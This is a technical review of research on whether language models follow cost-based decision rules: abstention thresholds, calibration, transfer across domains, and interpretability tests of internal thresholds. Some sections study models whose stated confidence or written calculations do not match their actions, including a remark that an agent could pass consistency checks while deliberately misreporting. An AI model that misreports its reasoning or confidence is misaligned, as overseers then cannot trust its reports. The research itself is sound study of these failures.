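The training had almost no effect after a small change of wording. At a threshold of 0.75, the models trained at two thresholds originally answered 1% of questions. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question, they answered 93–94%, and the model trained at four thresholds answered 93%. The original model answered 97% with the same line.

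The models also had trouble when given a penalty instead of a threshold. With penalties of 1, 3 and 4 points, equivalent to thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.8, the models trained at two thresholds answered 32% to 42% of questions and didn't become more cautious as the penalty rose. Training at four thresholds didn't help, since that model answered 39%, 40% and 43%. The threshold always appeared in the same sentence during training, so the models could learn how to respond to a number in that sentence without connecting it to the cost of an error.

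Moon also checked what the models used to choose which questions to answer. The models chose better than a simple policy based on features such as the topic's popularity, but no better than a policy based on how often other models got each question right, or than a copy trained on labels from a different model. Moon concludes that the models had learned which questions are generally hard, rather than which ones they themselves were likely to get wrong.

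A trial with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was more encouraging. Training at two thresholds raised its score at the held-out threshold of 0.75 from −0.054 to 0.088 points per question, where always abstaining scores 0. Training on its own labels also worked better than training on another model's. Qwen had been right more often on the training questions, so 29% of its targets at 0.9 were answers, which gave it many more examples of when to answer under a strict threshold. But the trial used one seed and 500 questions, and a better score at one threshold doesn't show that the model's decisions follow the threshold in general.

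### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can handle new cost ratios without retraining by applying the threshold in code, as Wang and colleagues did with a model's stated confidence. For a ratio R of 7 or 300, the code computes the threshold as 1 − 1/R. Raising the threshold can then only remove answers, so coverage can't rise.

Wu and colleagues turned to this approach after their random thresholds failed. They trained the model to state its confidence, s, with a reward that averages over all possible thresholds. The code answers at thresholds below s and abstains above it. To keep penalties from growing without limit, they rescaled the rewards to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining. Averaged over thresholds from 0 to 1, the reward is 2s − s² if the answer is right and −s² if it is wrong. A model whose true chance of being right is p therefore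 earns

2ps − s²

on average, which is highest when s = p. At p = 0.7, stating 0.7 earns 0.49, while stating 0.5 or 0.9 earns 0.45. The reward gives the model a reason to report its chance of being right accurately, and it never has to read a threshold.

After this 4-billion-parameter model was trained on maths, its stated confidence on SimpleQA's factual questions was about as well calibrated as that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is some evidence that calibration can transfer to a new domain. But the model got far fewer questions right than the other two, and good calibration alone doesn't show that it could identify which questions were worth answering.

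Mohamadi and colleagues compared their separate models with a confidence-stating model trained by a similar method, RLCR. With no penalty, the two approaches scored about the same. At a penalty of 10, the model trained for that penalty scored 0.186 points per problem higher than the RLCR model. Applying the threshold to the RLCR model's stated confidence withheld too many right answers, so it solved only 43% of problems, compared with 63% for the other model. The RLCR results were almost identical at thresholds of 0.67 and 0.83, so the model must have stated very few confidences between those values, and a precise threshold is of little use when the probabilities are that coarse.

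Moon also tried to train OLMo 3 to state its confidence, with worse results. Two of the three copies stated 29% confidence for nearly every answer. The code would then abstain almost every time at a threshold of 0.75, and changing the threshold to 0.6 or 0.9 would make no difference.

Using the probability of "true" worked better, but only after recalibration, which converts the model's raw probabilities into observed success rates. On OLMo 3, applying the threshold to the recalibrated probabilities scored higher than the trained decisions at thresholds from 0.3 to 0.75, but slightly lower than always abstaining at 0.9. Recalibration needs graded answers, and Moon found that 200 were enough to beat always abstaining at a threshold of 0.75, but 100 were not.

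Those answers also need to come from questions similar to the ones the model will be tested on. Moon recalibrated the 12 small open models on TriviaQA and applied the recalibration to PopQA, which covers many obscure subjects. At a threshold of 0.75, the models answered 29% of the questions and scored lower than if they had always abstained. The size of the loss implies that only about 52% of those answers were right. When recalibrated on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, the models were too cautious. At the same threshold, they answered only 11% of the questions, and about 89% of those answers were right.

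The conversion keeps the questions in the same order of confidence, so the transfer failed because the cutoff fell in the wrong place. TriviaQA and PopQA differ in topic and difficulty, and Moon's experiment can't show which difference mattered. A company that applies the threshold in external code can use any new cost ratio exactly, but it may need a new set of graded cases if it moves from loans to insurance claims.

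### Does reinforcement learning generalise better?

The training method might also matter. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) argue in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) tends to memorise its training data, while reinforcement learning (RL) learns rules that carry over to new variants. In one of their tests, a card game, the player must combine four cards into an arithmetic expression that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt states the new values.

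In the other test, a model trains to navigate city streets using compass directions such as "north" and then has to use relative ones such as "left". Both tests use Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, with the cards and streets described in text or shown as images. The table gives the success rate under the new rule. For navigation, this is the share of correct steps.

| Task | Before further training | After SFT | After RL |
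|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the models worse under the new rule in every case, and reinforcement learning made them better. But the gains in the card game were small, and the model still failed about 85% of the time. The models could also apply the new rules to some extent before reinforcement learning, so it may have strengthened an existing ability instead of teaching a new one. Chu and colleagues still used supervised training first, to stabilise the format of the model's answers, and found that reinforcement learning needed this step.

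The training rule never changed in these experiments, so a model could always count a king as 10 without reading the prompt. A model trained with one fixed penalty can likewise ignore the stated costs. In Sokoban experiments by Lin and colleagues, training on varied commands helped supervised models follow new ones, which suggests that variation in the training data matters more than the training method.

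Results on abstention don't favour reinforcement learning either. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues and Mohamadi and colleagues, models trained with it responded little or not at all to the stated costs, even though the costs varied during training. Moon's supervised model with four thresholds went from answering 64% of questions to almost none. These results aren't directly comparable, because the models and questions differ, and a model that gets most maths problems right has less reason to abstain. Still, they show that reinforcement learning does not reliably teach a model to respond to stated costs, and that supervised training can produce a large response.

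A direct comparison would train the same model by both methods on the same cost ratios, with p stated in each prompt, then test it on new ratios such as the 6 and 50 in the earlier loan example. Training some copies to write out the expected cost before deciding would also be useful. Moon's models learned only to answer or abstain, and a model that writes out the multiplication may adapt to a new ratio more easily than one that decides without it.

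## What does a failed transfer say about what the model learned?

Suppose a lender trains a model to decide correctly which loan applications to escalate, then gives it insurance claims, and it gets a third of those decisions wrong. The model may have learned only habits specific to loans. It may also have learned the rule but misjudged its accuracy on claims, misread the cost of a mistake, or multiplied incorrectly. Each cause needs a different fix, and the error rate alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

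### From a failure to its cause

Each test in the table changes or supplies one part of the decision and leaves the rest alone.

| Failure | Possible causes | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions don't change with the stated costs | No rule for using costs; no usable probability; probabilities that all lie on one side of the thresholds | State p in the prompt, and choose costs that put the threshold first below it and then above it |
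| Decisions change when the prompt mentions costs, but not with their size | A general habit of caution; confusion about which cost is which | Keep the sentence fixed and change only the number, including ratios below 1 |
| Errors on new framings only | A misread payoff; a different goal, such as avoiding risk; an arithmetic slip on unfamiliar amounts | Ask what each action pays in each outcome, then restate those amounts in a familiar framing |
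| Errors on new domains only | A poor probability; the wrong number taken from the prompt; a rule tied to familiar words | State p, then remove every other number, then replace the subject's vocabulary with neutral words |
| The stated probability moves with the stakes | Random variation; costs that affect the estimate; a number copied from the prompt; a report made to fit the decision | Repeat identical prompts, leave out the printed threshold, and ask for the probability before giving the costs |

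An experimenter can also supply the steps of a decision one at a time. For example, a model might wrongly act on an insurance claim with p = 0.70 and R = 4. The first new prompt states that p is 0.70. If the model now escalates, its own estimate was probably too high. If it still acts, the next prompt restates the costs in a sentence familiar from training, which would correct a misread payoff. A third prompt gives the two expected costs, 1.20 for acting and 1 for a review. If the model escalates only then, it either can't do the calculation or doesn't know that it should. Asking it to write out its work can show which, because the work will contain a wrong product if it miscalculated and no product if it didn't know the rule. If the model acts even when given both expected costs, it isn't choosing the action with the lower expected cost.

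This procedure has two weaknesses. If two steps are faulty, repairing one may change nothing, so the experimenter should also try the additions together. Any added sentence may also affect the decision for reasons unrelated to its content, as the irrelevant text did in the experiments by Watanabe and colleagues. A control prompt with an irrelevant sentence of the same length would help rule this out.

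Arithmetic errors also produce a recognisable pattern, because a small one changes the decision only near the threshold. At R = 8 and p = 0.87, the expected cost of acting is 1.04, and a slight error can bring it below 1. At R = 20 and p = 0.60, the expected cost is 8, so the model would have to be wrong by a factor of eight to make the same mistake. Frequent wrong decisions far from the threshold therefore point to some other cause.

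### What behaviour leaves open

More than one policy can pass any finite set of cases. On the earlier grid of 20 loan cases, for example, a model could sort accuracy and the cost ratio into four bands each. The accuracy bands are below 0.75, 0.75 to 0.90, 0.90 to 0.95, and higher. The cost bands are below 4, 4 to just under 10, 10 to just under 20, and higher. The model numbers the bands from 1 (lowest) to 4 and acts when the accuracy band is at least as high as the cost band. It uses both quantities, scores 20 out of 20 and gets all seven pairs right, but it never multiplies. At R = 9 and p = 0.80, both values fall in band 2, so it acts, at an expected cost of 1.80. Testing that case would reveal the error, but a policy with finer bands would pass it too.

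A failed transfer is also ambiguous. Psychologists distinguish competence, what a system knows or can do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. In 2020 Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons between people and machines. For example, a model that takes "costs 4× more" literally can lose marks even though it applies the rule correctly.

However, if an experimenter can always blame a failure on some other step, no failure will ever count against the claim that the model has competence in the rule. Anyone who makes that claim should say in advance which step is at fault, and the failures should stop when the experimenter supplies that step.

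### Does the model act on the probability it states?

When the experimenter can't supply p, the model has to report it, and its report may differ from whatever drives its decision. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often express their uncertainty accurately but fail to use it to reduce their losses. But the models would behave the same way if they acted on a different, more confident estimate that they didn't report.

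In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues set two conditions for trusting a model's stated probabilities. The first, described earlier, is that the model's diagnoses shouldn't reveal information missing from those probabilities. The second is that the model should shift towards actions that suit an ill patient as its stated probability of illness rises.

All 16 combinations of four models and four medical tasks failed the first condition. To measure how large the failure was, the researchers predicted each patient's true medical condition from the stated probability, with and without the model's action. Adding the action reduced the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout but only about 5% for GPT-5 at high reasoning. Results were better for the second condition. Choices clearly shifted in the right direction in nine combinations, and only one, Llama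 on children's fevers, clearly violated the condition.

A stated probability is therefore a fair guide to what the stronger models act on, but a worse one for Llama. Passing both conditions still proves little. A model that reports random numbers and acts at random would pass the first, because its actions contain no information about the patient. Yamin and colleagues say that passing is closer to failing to disprove the report than to proving it, and that a sophisticated agent could pass while deliberately misreporting.

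Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found sharper contradictions. They first asked seven models to bet on a fair coin in a market that put the chance of heads at 25% or 75%. GPT-4o and both Gemini 2.5 models placed the best possible bet every time, and only Gemma 2 9B ever chose the wrong side. The models then bet on real questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, where they had to estimate the probabilities themselves. Each model bet on the side favoured by its own confidence at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually bet against it.

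The market price is also evidence, so a model might reasonably revise its estimate after seeing it. This could explain small bets, but not reversed ones. If a model's estimate starts at 80% and the market is at 60%, moving part of the way towards the market leaves the estimate above 60%, so "yes" is still the better bet.

A simpler mistake might explain some of the reversals. If a model is 60% confident of "yes" and the market is at 75%, "no" is the better bet, but the model could bet on "yes" because it thinks that outcome is more likely. A fair coin can't be used to detect this mistake, because both sides are equally likely. So success with the coin doesn't show that a model can compare its own probability with a price. Whatever the cause, the models chose sides consistently. When Pal and colleagues changed the goal from maximising money to maximising its logarithm, which favours smaller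 bets, the models' choices of side had a correlation of about 0.9 with their earlier ones.

In another experiment, Pal and colleagues told the models to use a search tool only if they were unsure of an answer. This test works without an agreed threshold for being unsure, because searches should become rarer as confidence rises. Searches generally did become rarer, but the relation was only moderate, and it was close to zero for Mistral's verbal confidence and for the confidence inferred from Llama's token probabilities.

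The models' actions were also more consistent with confidence measured by sampling, which counts how often a model repeats an answer, than with verbal confidence. On a scale from −1 to 1, average consistency was 0.614 for sampling and 0.361 for verbal confidence, although their average calibration errors were similar, at 0.117 and 0.127. Part of this gap may come from the tasks, because the researchers used sampling only with open models whose answers a user challenged, and verbal confidence only for betting and searching. They think that poor measurement and the lack of any fixed internal confidence both contribute to the contradictions.

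A model's actions can also change while its stated probability hardly moves. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), a full panel of fabricated evidence made models 48 percentage points more likely to commit to an answer on questions that nobody could answer from the prompt, but raised their stated probabilities by only 3 points. In six open-weight models, a single cutoff on a signal elicited from the model separated answerable from unanswerable questions with 83.7% accuracy, compared with 67.9% for the models' own choices to answer or decline. The 83.7% figure is inflated because it uses the best cutoff, but the models do seem to have had useful information that they didn't use when choosing whether to answer.

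A model can also act consistently on a wrong probability, as in the earlier heart disease example. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), a study of games with hidden information, points out that a model with well-calibrated probabilities can still act incoherently.

### Changing a step inside the model

With an open model, researchers can intervene directly on a step of the decision. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) did this with Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, on a task much like applying a threshold. The prompt tells Alpaca to say yes only if a price lies between two limits, such as $3 and $8. The researchers wrote several algorithms that would solve the task. One checks separately whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. Another compares the price's distance from the midpoint with half the distance between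 the limits.

Researchers tested which algorithm describes Alpaca by copying part of its internal activity from one prompt into another. Suppose Alpaca must say whether a price falls between two limits, and the right answer is "no" for both $2, which is too low, and $9, which is too high. If Alpaca checks each limit separately, some part of its activity should record that $9 is above the lower limit. Copying that part into the $2 run should change the answer to "yes", because $2 is already below the upper limit. If Alpaca doesn't check the limits separately, there is no reason to expect a "yes" from combining two prompts that each produce a "no".

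The relevant activity may be spread over many neurons, so researchers rotate the activations of both runs, swap the part that lines up with the proposed variable, reverse the rotation and let the model continue (*Bucketing the Good Apples*, 2026). The score is the share of swaps after which the model's answer matches the algorithm's prediction.

The algorithm with two checks scored 86%, and a version that tracked only the lower check scored 90%. The midpoint algorithm scored 70%, and one that stored the bracket as a unit scored 72%. With a random rotation, the first two would score about 50% and the last two about 60%. Alpaca answers 85% of the questions correctly, which limits how high the scores can normally go.

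Wu and colleagues then tested whether the same internal variable worked under new conditions. They located the lower check using a bracket of $5.49 to $8.49, and it scored 95% on a bracket of $2.51 to $5.51. The two-check algorithm scored 83% both when they put irrelevant text before the instruction and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". These results are stronger evidence than correct answers alone because they indicate that the model uses the same intermediate step in several versions of the task.

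The study also found some evidence inside the network for the distinction between competence and performance. On 1,000 questions that Alpaca answered wrongly, the two-check algorithm still scored 71%, and the high scores came from similar places in the network. Alpaca may have made the right checks and then lost the answer at a later step. But the evidence is modest, since 71% is not far above 50%.

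The researchers tested this mechanism only on brackets between $2.50 and $7.50 wide, because Alpaca made too many errors on others. The prompt also stated both limits, whereas a model following a cost rule has to derive its threshold from the costs. A comparable experiment on escalation would use p = 0.80, where a model should act at R = 4 and escalate at R = 10. Copying the internal threshold from the R = 10 prompt into the R = 4 prompt should make the model escalate. If the copy still worked when the R = 10 prompt was about hotel bookings and gave its costs in dollars, the model would be using the same internal threshold across both domains and both framings.

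A match can be misleading because the method uses training to find the part to swap. Wu and colleagues applied their method to an untrained network with random weights, which couldn't do the task, and got scores of up to 69%, about what always guessing the more common label would achieve. Those scores fell to zero under the changed conditions, so the argument depends on testing under those conditions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) asks whether this kind of matching, known as causal abstraction, is enough to explain a model. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) cites it for the concern that some ways of mapping activity to variables make a match weaker evidence. The 2026 paper also objects that researchers must propose an algorithm before they have studied the model, and that the score compares only final outputs.

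### Is "rule or pattern" a false choice?

A model may combine many heuristics instead of using a single rule or shortcut. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models do sums with a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple feature of the problem. The researchers classify one neuron, for example, as favouring results between 4 and 6. Together, such neurons may produce the right total even though none of them can add on its own.

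*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) found something similar for measurements. A general procedure for comparing 900 grams with 1.2 kilograms would convert both to one unit. Intervening on separate internal signals for the difference in numbers and the difference in units changed the models' decisions more than intervening on the converted values did. A model that compares quantities this way might struggle with a prompt in which an error wastes two hours and a review takes 30 minutes, because the error takes four times as long as the review even though 2 is smaller than 30. Mixed units would therefore be useful in a cost test.

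If even arithmetic works this way, the question of whether a model has learned a rule or a pattern may have no clear answer. The distinction can also matter little in practice. Suppose a model stores thresholds for certain cost ratios and treats any other ratio as the nearest stored one below it. If it treats R as R₀, it acts on some cases that it should escalate, and acting on the worst of them costs R/R₀ − 1 reviews more than escalating it would. With stored ratios 10% apart, the excess is never more than a tenth of a review. It would take 34 stored ratios to cover everything from 2 to 50, and a lender whose costs stay within that range would lose little if the model hadn't learned the formula.

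Outside the range, at a ratio of 200, the same model would use its highest stored ratio, about 46, and could lose more than three reviews on a single case. A model that calculates expected costs would not have this limit. Within the range, a general rule with an overconfident probability errs in the same direction everywhere, while a collection of partial procedures is more likely to fail only in some places, where its parts don't fit together.

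Some evidence also suggests that models learn general procedures. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama reuses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. Finding the month five months after October would then involve the sum 10 + 5. Transferring a cost rule likewise requires reusing one calculation in a new subject.

Both descriptions can also be true of one model at different levels. Alpaca's check against the lower limit might consist of many small heuristics about digits, yet behave as one yes-or-no variable in the rest of the computation. Asking whether a model learned a rule or a pattern is therefore less useful than measuring the range of costs, framings and domains over which its parts together produce the same decisions as the rule, and how large the losses are outside that range.

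### Does the written calculation drive the decision?

When a model writes out an expected cost before stating its choice, the calculation may not show how it chose, because the model could have selected an action first and written a calculation to match.

Editing the model's written calculation can test whether the decision depends on it. For a loan with p = 0.91 and R = 20, the model should write that 20 × 0.09 = 1.80 and escalate. The experimenter changes 1.80 to 0.80, deletes everything after it and has the model continue from there. If the decision depends on the written figure, the model should now act. If it still escalates, it may have used the numbers in the prompt or detected the error. A second edit can help separate these explanations by changing 0.09 to 0.02 and the product to 0.40, so that the arithmetic is correct but the starting figure disagrees with the prompt. A third edit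 rewords the calculation but keeps its numbers, and the decision should stay the same.

When the prompt gave no accuracy, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's fine-tuned model invented one and chose actions that matched it. The action may have followed from the written calculation, or the cost ratio may have already determined it. Editing the invented figure and checking whether the action changes would show which explanation is right.

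Smolin and Wilder provide more direct evidence that written reasoning has an effect, although they sampled different texts instead of editing one. They had Gemma 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases in each subject, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in a model's answers on the same case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. A model's decisions were also generally easier to predict from probabilities it gave after the same reasoning than from those it gave after a different piece.

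So the text does influence the answer. But the reasoning in this experiment was about the evidence, such as whether a player in a game was secretly the werewolf, not about error costs. A text's overall conclusion can also sway a later answer even if the model ignores the individual steps.

More reasoning doesn't always make a model's actions match its confidence, either. When Pal and colleagues told three open models to answer briefly and without step-by-step reasoning, the models' responses to a user's challenge became slightly more consistent with their confidence. Asking the models to state their confidence at the end of the answer raised consistency by 0.192 when the researchers measured confidence by sampling, but by only 0.009 when they measured it by token probabilities, so it is unclear whether the request changed how the models decided.

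### What fine-tuning reinforces

Records kept during training, before any transfer test, can help explain a later failure. In *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on maths problems with written solutions. Some models eventually reproduced almost every training solution word for word. A model had first reached the right answer to some problems with its own solution, but on others it went straight from wrong answers to copying the training solution.

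The researchers then made the models begin their solutions to training problems with "First" or "We know that", as a valid solution easily could. Accuracy fell sharply from nearly perfect, and most of all on problems that a model had rarely solved before it memorised the solution. This is a mild version of the editing test, and it shows that a correct written solution can depend on its exact opening words.

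A model's accuracy before memorisation also predicted its accuracy on new problems, explaining 88% to 97% of the variation across training runs and checkpoints, while its ordinary training accuracy was not predictive. But the new problems came from the same sources as the training problems, so the measure may not predict success with new cost ratios or payoffs. Kang and colleagues also chose the cutoff for memorisation that gave the best predictions, although one to three training runs were enough to set it.

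The measure could be misleading for cost rules. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju wrote all their target calculations from one template, so a model that did the calculation would still match its targets closely and look as if it had memorised them. Writing the same calculation in many ways would make copying easier to detect.

Ren and Sutherland (2024) offer a way to think about how training on one prompt affects another. As *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out their result, a small training step on prompt x with answer y changes the model's predictions on another prompt x′ by approximately

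Δ log π(y | x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y).

Here π is the probability the model gives to an answer, and η is the learning rate. G is the correction from the training example, which is small if the model already predicts the right answer. K measures how closely the two prompts are linked through the model's weights, and A converts the result into changes in the log-probabilities on x′. The formula describes a single predicted token, so it suits direct fine-tuning on the word "escalate" better than training on a long calculation.

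Suppose the training example is a loan with p = 0.70 and R = 4, for which the model should escalate. The prompt for the same loan with R = 2 differs by one digit, so K is probably large for the pair. Training on the first prompt then makes escalation more likely on the second, where the model should act. Training on an example with R = 2 has the opposite effect, and the model can fit both examples only by responding differently to the two digits. Without such pairs, little in the training would make the model's decisions depend on the cost.

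A prompt about choosing between a flat and a contingent fee has the opposite problem. It can have the same p and the same threshold as a familiar prompt but share so few words with it that K is small, so training on the familiar prompt would barely affect it. This might explain why the models that Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues fine-tuned directly in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* did worse on whole payoff classes missing from their training. The explanation is a conjecture until someone measures K between such prompts. If it is right, then among prompts with equal p and equal costs, errors should be most common where K is smallest. This is easiest to check for supervised training, where the targets stay fixed. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the framework to reinforcement learning, where the model generates new training answers at every step,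 so the examples that affect the model's answer to a given prompt keep changing.
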